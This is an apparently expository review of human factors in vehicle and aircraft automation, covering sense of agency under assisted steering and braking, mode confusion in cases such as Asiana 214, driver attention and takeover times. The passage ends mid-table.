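Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) left the user in continuous control of a joystick and changed how much its movements counted. For *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, they ran two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used the joystick to keep a thin cursor at the centre of a white bar, which moved unpredictably and changed width. Without telling them, the computer shrank the tracking error, the distance between the cursor and the centre of the bar, by a set percentage. If *a* is the level of automation,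 then

displayed error = (1 − a) × error from the joystick alone

Suppose the joystick alone would put the cursor 40 pixels from the centre. The table shows what participants would see at several levels of automation, and how their ratings of control compared with those under manual control.

| Automation | Displayed error | Share of a joystick movement that reaches the cursor | Felt control compared with manual |
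|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 pixels | 100% | – |
| 33% | 26.8 pixels | 67% | Higher |
| 90% | 4 pixels | 10% | No significant difference |
| 95% | 2 pixels | 5% | Lower |
| 100% | 0 pixels | 0% | Lower |

The third column is calculated from the formula. At 90%, a joystick movement that would normally shift the cursor by 10 pixels shifts it by 1. Actual control has fallen by 90%, but the experiment found no loss of felt control.

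The first experiment tested manual control, 33%, 66% and full automation, and two conditions in which the computer enlarged the error. Felt control was 0.65 standard deviations higher at 33% automation than under manual control. At 66% automation, it did not differ significantly from either. Felt control was lower when the computer enlarged the error by 66%. The second experiment compared manual control with 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and full automation. Felt control at 80% to 90% did not differ significantly from manual control, but it was 0.54 standard deviations lower at 95% and 0.64 lower at 100%. Participants nevertheless rated their own performance highest under full automation.

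Ratings of felt control levelled off after 33% and seem to have begun falling before 80%. Between 90% and 95%, they dropped below the manual level. The two experiments used different people, so they can't show exactly where felt control peaked.

Ueda and colleagues attribute the drop to the gap between the cursor and the place where participants' own movements would have put it. This gap widened as assistance increased, because participants followed the bar less accurately. With a little help, they could not easily tell where the cursor would have been without it, and they credited themselves with the good result. At 95% the gap became too obvious for that. The outcome on the screen barely changed between 90% and 95%, so it does not easily explain the drop. In an analysis done after the experiment, felt control was lower where the gap was larger, which supports their explanation.

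If the explanation is right, the turning point should depend on how easily people can predict a vehicle's response. The researchers expect that the helmsman of a slow-responding tanker might keep a sense of agency at even higher levels of automation. A car responds quickly, so its turning point could be lower. The experiment also kept people unusually active, because the cursor vanished if they stopped moving it for more than a second. For both reasons, designers can't rely on the 90% figure to decide how much steering a car should do, especially if its driver has let go of the wheel.

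In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012) found that people lost some of their sense of control with much milder help. Twenty-four people used a mouse to hit one of two targets and heard a beep 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds later. An algorithm pulled the pointer towards the nearest target. With mild and medium help, the pointer moved only while the user was moving the mouse. With high help, it travelled to the target even if the user stopped moving the mouse.

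| Assistance | Average error in the estimated interval |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

A more negative error suggests stronger binding. Mild help made no detectable difference, but the estimates lengthened between mild and medium help (p < .01). They did not lengthen further when the pointer began to move by itself, although one would expect the largest loss of agency there. Coyle and colleagues describe a tipping point beyond which users lose their sense of agency. They may be right, but the change was only 26 milliseconds, the overall test was borderline (p = .05), and the experiment had no passive condition to show whether faster pointer movement alone changed the estimates.

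### Assisted steering and braking

The driving studies are small, but they are closer to the problem designers face. In *Investigating the Relationship between Assisted Driver’s SoA and EEG*, Yun, Wen and colleagues (2018) asked ten people, two of them without a driving licence, to keep a simulated car in the centre of its lane at 60 km/h. They drove unaided, with a program that intervened when the car strayed from the centre, or with fully automated steering, in which the wheel had no effect. On average, they rated their control lower with either form of automation than without it.

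The averages hide a split among the ten participants. Five rated their control about as high with the wheel disconnected as when they were steering. Yun and colleagues think these five probably did not notice the disconnection, because the program was pursuing the same goal as they were. The effect was clearest in the two participants without a licence.

Yun, Wen and colleagues had found hints of the same thing in an earlier pilot study, *Investigating the relationship between driver’s sense of agency and EEG*. Five men rated their control at 5.07 out of 7 when they steered, 3.79 when the program steered, and 3.31 when the car responded to the wheel 300 milliseconds late. Only the drop with delayed steering was statistically significant. One man, who had no licence, gave automated steering the same average rating as his own. The results show that some people can fail to notice a disconnected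 wheel, but five participants are too few to estimate how many drivers would.

Braking assistance produced a more encouraging result. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) put 19 male drivers in a simulator at about 60 km/h. In each of 40 trials, a car cut in 30 metres ahead and abruptly slowed to 46.8 or 28.8 km/h. Oncoming traffic prevented drivers from swerving, so they had to brake. In half the trials, the system began braking after 100 milliseconds, whereas drivers took about 700 to reach the pedal. When the car ahead slowed to 28.8 km/h, this head start saved about 5 metres of the gap.

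Drivers were not told about the assistance. Their ratings of control stayed above 5.1 out of 7 in every condition, with no detectable difference between driving with and without help (F(1,18) = 0.020, p = .888). They rated their own driving higher with help and kept a steadier speed afterwards, but not a significantly steadier distance. Nobody crashed in either condition, so the experiment could not show whether the assistance prevented collisions.

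### Why "no significant difference" isn't "no difference"

A difference this small (p = .888) would be common if the assistance had no effect, but it might also be common if the assistance had a modest effect, because ratings from 19 people are noisy. The p-value does not mean there is an 89% chance that felt control was unaffected.

The published figures allow a rough calculation of what the study can rule out. For a comparison of two conditions within the same people, the observed difference, in standard deviations of the drivers' individual differences, is

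√(F/n) = √(0.020/19) ≈ 0.03

and the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is about

2.10/√19 ≈ 0.48

The data are therefore compatible with both no loss and a loss of nearly half a standard deviation. For illustration, if the drivers' individual differences had a standard deviation of one point on the seven-point scale, that loss would be almost half a point. Wen and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a loss of 0.6 standard deviations, the size of the drop in the assisted-steering study. If the true loss were 0.3 standard deviations, they would have had only about a one-in-four chance of a significant result.

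Before claiming that assistance preserves felt control, a designer should decide how large a loss would matter, and then show that the confidence interval excludes it. With about 70 drivers and a one-sided test at the 5% level, an evaluator would have only an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.3 standard deviations, even if the true loss were zero. The same caution applies to Ueda and colleagues' results at 80% to 90% automation and to Coyle and colleagues' results with mild help.

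The design of the braking study also diluted any effect of the assistance. Drivers had assistance for at most four seconds, but rated their control after a trial of 20 to 27 seconds, most of which they had driven themselves. Toyota Research Institute funded the work and employed one of the researchers but, according to the paper, had no part in the design or analysis.

### What explains the disagreement

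Automation that removes a step takes an action away from the user, while automation that improves a movement leaves the user making it. When the machine chose the heading in Berberian and colleagues' simulator, the participants stopped choosing. Ueda and colleagues' participants kept tracking, so they could credit the good result to their own action.

The good result seems to be essential. In *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach* (Kumar and Srinivasan, 2014), 16 people used a joystick to steer one of eight "wolves" on a screen towards a "sheep". The wolf's direction was a weighted average of the joystick's and an algorithm's, with the user's share ranging from 25% to 100%. Participants generally felt more in control when their share was larger. They caught the sheep about 22% of the time, and their share made no significant difference to that, so the algorithm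 gave them no visible benefit. They felt more in control when they caught the sheep. In *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations* (2026), felt control over a cursor likewise rose with each increase in the user's share.

How researchers measure agency also affects the answer. Kumar and Srinivasan (2013), in *Hierarchical Control and Sense of Agency*, varied control in an aiming task with 13 volunteers by adding random movement to the scene. More control raised ratings whether or not people hit the target, but it strengthened binding only when they missed. Coyle and colleagues used only time estimates, while Ueda and colleagues and the driving researchers used only ratings. Their results might have been more or less alike if they had used the same measure, particularly since psychologists disagree about what binding measures.

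A shared goal doesn't guarantee that the help matches what the user intends. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm to an object with a joystick. The system blended the two commands much as Ueda and colleagues' did:

direction of movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

As α rose from 0 to 1, users performed the task better but felt less in control. One plausible reason is that an arm can reach a can by many routes, and the robot always favoured a straight line. If the user pushes forward while the target lies 40 degrees to the left, and the user's and robot's commands have equal weight, the arm sets off about 20 degrees to the left of where the user is pushing. Collier and colleagues suggest that a computer could continuously monitor this angle of disagreement as a rough warning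 that users may feel less in control. Ueda and colleagues' task left less room for such a conflict, because the cursor had only one right place to be at any moment.

This would also explain why emergency braking did not detectably lower felt control, while steering assistance did. A driver about to hit the car ahead wants to brake, and the system brakes sooner. A driver keeping to a lane may be content to drift a little or cut a corner, but steering assistance pushes the car back. However, Wen and colleagues did not include a condition in which the system acted against the driver's wishes, so they can't show that matching the driver's intention protected felt control. The braking may instead have been too brief to notice.

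Noticing the help probably matters, but it doesn't always reduce felt control. Coyle and colleagues' participants commented on differences between unassisted pointing and mild help, yet their estimates did not change. Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which assistance raised people's sense of agency even though they knew about it. By contrast, Collier and colleagues had taught their participants how the assistance worked, which may have helped them spot what the robot was doing. Yun and colleagues had warned theirs that the steering might sometimes fail to respond, which could have prompted them to look for failures.

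The most likely explanation is that people can accept help as part of their own action, but feel less in control once they notice the machine overriding them or making their input irrelevant. An experiment could test this by independently varying whether users know about the help and whether it follows their intended path. Until then, designers should not hide the assistance to protect users' sense of control, because drivers who don't notice it may think they have control that they don't.

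### Choosing what to hand over

A vehicle has to detect a situation, decide what to do and carry out the decision. A designer can automate each of these functions to a different degree, so a single level of automation is a poor way to specify the design.

**Detect.** None of these experiments isolates the effect of automatic detection on felt control. Berberian and colleagues automated it at every level, and the braking system combined it with the decision and the braking. An alert leaves the response to the user, so detection is a reasonable function to automate first. Its main drawback may be that users become less attentive. Wen and colleagues describe a study by Fu and others of automatic emergency braking with three sensitivities. Drivers were most engaged, and avoided every collision, with the version that missed half of the hazards. With the more sensitive versions, many failed to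 respond in time to a risk that the system had not detected. Designers therefore have to plan for the hazards that even good detection misses.

The flight simulator and balloon experiments give the strongest reason for caution about automating decisions, since people felt less in control when the machine made choices they had been making, even if they still pressed the button. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) argues that research has concentrated on movements and their effects, and proposes decisions as a separate level of agency. Designers should leave a choice with the user when there is time to make it, as in choosing a route or whether to overtake, unless automating it brings a clear benefit. When there is too little time, as with a car braking hard 30 metres ahead, the machine should decide, and most drivers would have made the same choice anyway.

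**Execute.** Designers can automate this function more than the others without greatly reducing users' sense of control, provided that users keep acting and the vehicle moves as they intend. For steering, designers can start with small corrections in a simulator and increase them, measuring at each setting how much the car still responds to the wheel and how much control drivers feel. Better performance alone doesn't justify increasing the corrections further. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied operating a robot manually than with full autonomy, although autonomy took significantly less effort.

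Pilots already use one version of this division when they choose a heading and the autopilot flies it. Berberian and colleagues called roughly this arrangement full operator control, and it produced the strongest sense of agency of the four levels they tested. They did not include a hand-flown condition, so a designer would have to add one to find out what pilots lose by handing over the flying itself.

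## Keeping users aware of which mode the automation is in

Users can share a task with a machine only if they know which parts the machine is doing. That depends on the *mode*, a state of the automation that determines what it controls and how it responds to a given input. *Mode confusion* occurs when a user is wrong about which mode is active. It often ends in an *automation surprise*, when the vehicle does something the user did not expect or fails to do something they were counting on. Until then, a confused user may feel entirely in control, because nothing has contradicted their belief.

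### How users lose track of the mode

The simplest cause of mode confusion is an input whose effect depends on the mode. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a NASA report that collects their studies of airline pilots, describes how this contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. The aircraft had a mode called open descent, in which the engines went to idle and the automation ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed. Pilots could select it by pulling a knob, but dialling in a lower altitude also selected it if the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. The pilot apparently did this without realising how close the aircraft was to that target. The crew discovered what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

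Automation can also change mode without a command from the pilot. In the Boeing 737-300, a pilot could tell the autopilot to climb at a chosen vertical speed. If the climb was so steep that the airspeed strayed too far from its target, the automation switched modes to keep the airspeed safe, and the rate of climb could change sharply. Javaux, Masson and De Keyser (1994), in *Beware of Agents when Flying Aircraft*, explain why such systems are hard to predict. Lowering the landing gear starts a fixed sequence, but a flight management system follows a sequence that conditions along the way can alter. They believe that designers had sometimes given these systems interfaces suited to a simple switch.

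One subsystem can switch off while another stays on. A car's lane centring may disengage because the camera can no longer detect the lane markings, while adaptive cruise control keeps holding the speed. On a straight road the car keeps moving smoothly for a while, so the driver can't tell from its motion that they now have to steer.

Displays may do little to help users tell which mode the automation is in. In one aircraft that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight-path angle in the same window, and 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who mistook the mode could descend four times as fast as intended.

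### What airline pilots did not know

To study how pilots used the 737-300's flight management system, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it still had modes and features they didn't understand. These figures may be too high, because only 15% of the pilots responded and those who had been surprised had more reason to reply.

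Twenty-eight of the incident reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and 38 concerned how the automation calculated and followed a vertical path. In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew did not enter the new cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the displayed point for starting the descent, the autopilot, autothrottle and vertical navigation mode were all engaged, but the aircraft stayed level. By the time they had worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the automation put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

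Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft during 15 simulator sessions. The pilots soon mastered the standard procedures, but even in the last sessions many had trouble with unfamiliar situations and mode changes they had not commanded.

For the third study, the researchers based a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on the problems they had already found. Twenty pilots flew it. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this type, and six were finishing their training.

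| What the pilots had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main autothrottle indications during the takeoff run | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| Say how to leave the approach mode once it was following the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
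| Give the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 knew it |

The first result is the most worrying because, below 64 knots, the autothrottle would push the thrust levers forward again after the pilot had pulled them back, returning the engines to takeoff power while the crew were trying to stop. Of the four pilots who answered correctly, one was following what he took to be standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it. However, the pilots described the manoeuvre without performing it. In a real takeoff they might have felt the levers move and held them back, as some said they would, though Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who didn't understand the autothrottle would be ready for this.

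On the final approach, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides the descent, and the corresponding indications vanished from the main display. They estimate that some pilots took several minutes to notice, despite looking straight at the display. The researchers conclude that removing something from a display is a poor way to announce a problem.

Eleven times during the experiment, a pilot entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode for reaching it. The six trainees made nine of these mistakes. Sarter and Woods suspect that the layout contributed, because pilots typed most of the targets on one panel and pressed the mode button on another.

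The researchers had chosen situations likely to cause trouble, so the figures don't show how often pilots make these mistakes on ordinary flights. But they do show that experienced pilots can have gaps in their knowledge without being aware of them. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Designers therefore can't find out whether users understand the modes just by asking them.

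### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck the seawall in front of its runway at San Francisco, killing three of the 291 passengers. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) recounts the accident from the investigation report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service, so the crew had to judge the approach largely by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. His instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a third pilot was observing.

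Two modes matter for what followed. In *flight level change*, the autopilot climbs or descends to the altitude the pilot has selected. In *hold*, the autothrottle leaves the thrust levers where they are and doesn't control airspeed.

| What the pilot flying did | What he expected | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 nautical miles out and 450 feet too high, set 3,000 feet as the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing | No immediate effect | Continued the descent |
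| Selected flight level change | A faster descent | Began climbing towards 3,000 feet, raising the nose and adding thrust |
| Disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers to idle and pushed the nose down | The autothrottle would go on controlling speed | Put the autothrottle in hold |
| Selected a landing speed of 137 knots | The autothrottle would maintain 137 knots | Left the engines at idle while the speed fell |

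None of the three pilots noticed the change to hold, although it appeared on the mode display. At 500 feet the speed had dropped to exactly 137 knots and the aircraft was only slightly above the correct path, so two of the most obvious signs looked right. But the engines were at 24% of their maximum rotation speed instead of about 56%, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing at this point, but they continued.

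At 219 feet, the lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was well below its approach path. The instructor said, "It's low." The pilot flying pulled back on the control column, which slowed the aircraft further. At 114 knots the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward, but the aircraft was too slow and too low to climb away.

According to FlightGlobal, the pilot told investigators he was "astonished" that the autothrottle had not maintained speed. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an NTSB investigator who traced his surprise to two false beliefs. The pilot thought the system would resume speed control after he moved the levers by hand. He also thought the autothrottle would re-engage automatically to keep the speed from falling dangerously low, but this feature did not work in hold mode.

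The crew came close to solving the problem by accident. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the investigation, explains that with the autopilot off, turning off both pilots' flight directors, which show them which way to steer, would have returned the autothrottle to controlling speed. The crew turned off both, but never at the same time. Pilots knew an informal routine for switching them off and on again, but Boeing's manuals for the 777 did not mention it.

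The investigators and the airline disagreed about how much to blame the design. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* identifies the probable cause as the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed, the unintended loss of automatic speed control and the late decision to abandon the landing. It says the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had explained inadequately, contributed to the crash. KQED reported that Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor their speed, but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained it in hold mode. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

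Mode confusion can't be the whole explanation, because the airspeed was displayed in front of all three pilots. They were tired, and the pilot flying had not announced his mode changes, which made it harder for the others to catch the mistake. But Asiana's complaint about the design has merit. Other Asiana pilots shared the misunderstanding, and FlightGlobal reports that other pilots of the 777 and 787 had similar trouble understanding how the autothrottle and autopilot worked together. Designers should expect a mistake that many trained pilots make. The pilot flying also still had control over thrust and could have pushed the levers forward at any time, but he believed the automation was controlling the speed.

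### Mode confusion in cars

Cars have fewer modes than airliners, but drivers get little or no training in them and may switch between cars that work differently. According to *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025), lane centring in Ford and Nissan systems at the time of the study stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, but in Tesla and General Motors systems it did not. Steering slightly to avoid a pothole could therefore interrupt lane centring in one car but not in another.

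Drivers may also mistake the level of automation. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating alerts for automated cars, cites observations by Dogan and colleagues that drivers of Level 2 cars sometimes do other tasks, as if the car were Level 3. This might be mode confusion, or the drivers may have known they were supposed to supervise and decided to take the risk.

Researchers often have trouble telling mode awareness from mode confusion. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* questions the common practice of taking behaviour that suits the active mode as a sign of awareness and unsuitable behaviour as a sign of confusion. A driver can keep both hands on the wheel out of habit while believing that the car is steering. Road tests have the same problem. In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020), researchers observed 21 drivers using a partly automated car on a public highway in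 normal traffic. Even in these realistic conditions, an observer can't be sure from behaviour alone what a driver believes.

An evaluator should therefore also ask drivers who is steering, who is controlling the speed, and what would happen if they let go of the wheel. Sarter and Woods put similar questions to their pilots during quiet parts of the flight. They warn that a question can remind people of something they would not have thought of themselves. To avoid this, the evaluator can surprise some drivers, for example by silently turning off lane centring in a simulator, without asking them anything beforehand.

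### Comparing the machine with the user's idea of it

Designers can find many mode problems on paper before anyone drives the car. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) shows how, starting with an incident that happened to Degani. One rainy night, Degani set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, Degani pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was engaged. Nothing in the car showed that it was. On the exit ramp, Degani took a foot off the accelerator to slow down for a bend. Just below 40, the cruise control cut in, and Degani lost control of the car as it sped into the junction, where there were luckily no other cars.

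Andre and Degani listed the states of the cruise control and the events that moved it from one to another. While the driver is pressing the accelerator, the system might be switched on with no speed set, or it might be engaged with a set speed of 40. The switches look the same in both cases, but when the driver releases the pedal, the car keeps slowing in the first case and stops slowing at 40 in the second. So even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have predicted its behaviour from what was visible, and would have had to remember what they had done earlier in the drive.

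This fault differs from the one in the Asiana cockpit, where the display showed the mode but the pilot misunderstood what the automation would do. Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann later developed a formal method that can detect both faults. The designer describes the machine as a set of states and events, does the same for the user's simpler idea of it, and runs the two descriptions side by side. Any point where they differ on something the user needs to know could cause mode confusion.

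A hypothetical Level 2 car has one button for its automation. If the camera loses the lane markings, lane centring stops but cruise control stays on. When the markings return, lane centring resumes by itself. The driver thinks the automation is either on or off, and assumes that turning the wheel switches it off, as pressing the brake does.

| | State | Who steers | Who controls speed | What changes the state |
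|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | Off | Driver | Driver | Button → both on |
| | Both on | Car | Car | Markings lost → cruise only; button or brake → off |
| | Cruise only | Driver | Car | Markings found → both on; button or brake → off |
| **Driver's model** | Off | Driver | Driver | Button → on |
| | On | Car | Car | Button, brake or turning the wheel → off |

Now suppose that the driver doesn't notice the mode display, and step through a short drive. Both models start at "off".

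| Event | Machine | Driver's model | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver presses the button | Both on | On | They agree |
| 2. The markings disappear | Cruise only | On | **Nobody is steering** |
| 3. The driver sees the car drifting and turns the wheel | Cruise only | Off | **The driver expects the car to slow down, but it holds its speed** |
| 4. The markings return | Both on | Off | **The wheel moves when the driver doesn't expect it** |
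| 5. The driver presses the button to get the automation back | Off | On | **Nobody is steering or controlling the speed** |
| 6. The driver brakes | Off | Off | They agree |

The automation has three states and the driver's mental model has only two, so there are six possible combinations. This drive passes through all six, and the driver's model matches the automation's actual state in only two of them. The driver acts reasonably throughout. Step 5 is the worst because the driver asks for help and loses the help they already had.

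The designer can then change the machine and repeat the exercise. With separate buttons for on and off, pressing "on" at step 5 would leave both functions running, which is what the driver believes. If lane centring came back only when the driver asked for it, step 4 would not happen. Neither change fixes step 2, because the designer can't stop road markings from wearing away. Switching off cruise control along with lane centring would let the driver feel the car slowing, but it might surprise the driver behind. The better solution is a signal strong enough to make the driver notice the third state.

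The method shows which confusions are possible, but not how common they are. It also depends on getting the user's model right, so the designer should draw on user interviews as well as the manual. Users may not have read the manual, or it may leave out something important, as with the 777. A real car has many more states than this one, so a designer would normally use a computer to search the combinations.

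### Remedies

Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes. Their evidence is indirect. Pilots managed with a few familiar modes and often knew the others only partly. But the experienced pilots in their experiment used different modes for different situations. Near the ground, most used simple modes that needed little typing. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 79% of them reprogrammed the computer, whereas 83% of the trainees used a simple mode. Some extra modes are therefore worth having for professionals who fly with them every week. The case for cutting modes is stronger in cars, because most drivers will never learn when to use each one. If a designer has to keep a mode, removing an automatic transition into it can still help, as in the example above.

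The mode display needs to be somewhere users look. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, reports how soon people first looked at different places during manual driving, automated driving and the transitions between them. They looked at the speedometer sooner when driving manually or handing over to the car than when the car was driving itself, and at a tablet sooner when the car was driving than when they were. A small symbol beside the speedometer is therefore in a poor place to tell a driver that automation has stopped. However, the study didn't test whether a symbol elsewhere would improve drivers' understanding.

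*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a display always show the current mode, what the system is trying to do in that mode, and what will cause the mode to change. This is design advice, not a tested result, but it addresses a real weakness in the Asiana cockpit. When the pilot selected flight level change, he would have been more likely to notice his mistake if the display had read "climbing to 3,000 feet" instead of only naming the mode. Sarter and Woods also suggest a history display that shows what the automation has been doing and what it will do next.

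Even a clear display may not be enough. The NTSB cited research showing that pilots often miss changes on the mode display, especially unexpected ones. Sarter and Woods suggest signalling changes through sound or touch, because the user's eyes are often busy, but acknowledge that there was little research to guide the details. Timing also matters. The 777 gave an audible warning when its speed had fallen to 120 knots, but by then it was within about 200 feet of the water. A sound when the autothrottle went into hold would have come when the plane was more than 1,000 feet higher.

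If every mode change made a noise, users would probably learn to ignore the noise. Designers should keep sounds and vibrations for changes that require the user to do something, such as the loss of lane centring, and use a quieter visual signal for the rest. They should also avoid signalling a loss only by turning a green symbol grey, because users may be slow to notice it, as pilots were with the missing indications on final approach.

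Another option is to require the user's approval before the automation changes mode. Sarter and Woods think this could help users follow what the system is doing, but they object that automation that constantly needs approval defeats its purpose of reducing work. Approval also can't be required for every change, because a car that can no longer detect the lane can't keep steering until the driver approves. Requiring approval suits changes that give the automation more to do, such as resuming lane centring, because a short delay does no harm.

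Some designers would go further and have the machine block commands that look like mistakes. This would require information about what the user intended, and Javaux and colleagues point out that cockpit automation had no representation of the pilot's intentions. In the Asiana cockpit, flight level change with 3,000 feet selected was a sensible command for a pilot who wanted to climb. A second pilot could have recognised the mistake more easily if the pilot flying had announced the mode. Calling out mode changes needs no new equipment, but a driver alone in a car has no one else to hear them.

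People may get a false idea of a system from its name before they have used it. Drivers could not tell from the names that Tesla's Autopilot required them to keep their hands on the wheel, while General Motors' Super Cruise was designed for hands-free driving.

Owners' knowledge is not always reliable either. *Do I have it?*, a survey of 1,487 US owners of cars with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard, starts from the problem that many drivers misjudge what their car's automation can do. A manufacturer can easily test a system's name before using it by asking drivers who know only the name whether they would still need to steer, watch the road and be ready to brake.

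## Keeping supervisors attentive and ready to take over

A driver who knows which mode is active can still fail to act in time. After the automation has worked faultlessly for half an hour, drivers may look at the road less, or look at it without thinking about what could go wrong.

### Why supervising is harder than it looks

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* why automating most of a job predictably leads to this. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the automation and stepping in when it fails. People find it tiring to watch for rare failures and are bad at it. They also lose the skills they need to step in, because they no longer practise them. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases operators' need for training.

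Better automation also makes the supervisor's job harder in one respect, because people easily miss things that rarely happen. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites two laboratory studies of how people spot hazards in very short clips of traffic. When half of the clips contained a hazard, people reached 80% accuracy with less than half a second of footage. When only 1% contained one, they missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. A driver using reliable automation has similarly little reason to expect a hazard, although watching clips is different from driving.

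The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. Suppose a car has stopped in the lane ahead:

1. **Perception:** the driver sees the car.
2. **Understanding:** the driver realises that it isn't moving.
3. **Projection:** the driver foresees that the automation won't brake and that the cars will collide.

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can check only whether the first level is possible.

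### What happens when the automation fails

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) asked people to make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that recommended or made the choice. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide, particularly after full automation. They had perceived the relevant information but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris think this was mainly because people had been passively receiving the system's answers instead of working things out themselves.

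*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. The more the automation did, the better people performed while it worked and the worse they performed when it failed. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing what to do. Besides the loss of felt control, this is a second reason to be cautious about automating decisions.

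Paying attention to the road may not be enough either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied 106 drivers on a test track. After about 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, the car in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers in this part of the analysis (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Some may have thought a rubbish bag wasn't worth avoiding, or that the researchers wouldn't let them come to harm. But the NTSB cites the study as evidence that drivers can detect a hazard and still wait for the automation to respond, which is a failure of projection.

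### Air France flight 447

Airline pilots have much more training than drivers, but they can also struggle when they suddenly have to take over from automation. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

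The copilots noticed the disconnection at once, and one took the controls. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Keeping the nose and engine power roughly where they were would have kept the aircraft safe. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the water less than three minutes later.

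The warning's design made the situation harder to understand. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the sensor readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could therefore set the warning off again.

The BEA found that the copilots had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. It also pointed to their surprise, poor coordination, and cockpit displays that may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. Inattention explains little here, because the crew took over within seconds. They had manual control throughout the descent but never recognised that the aircraft had stalled.

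### How much time a takeover needs

A Level 3 car has to give the driver enough warning to resume control. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, De Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when the request included a sound or vibration, and more slowly when using a handheld device.

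At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres per second. If the driver brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs another

v² / (2a) = 33.3² / (2 × 8) ≈ 69 metres

to stop. The table shows how much time this leaves the driver when something is blocking the lane.

| Time from warning to obstacle at constant speed | Distance to obstacle | Time the driver has before they must brake hard |
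|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 100 metres | 0.9 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 167 metres | 2.9 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 233 metres | 4.9 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 333 metres | 7.9 seconds |

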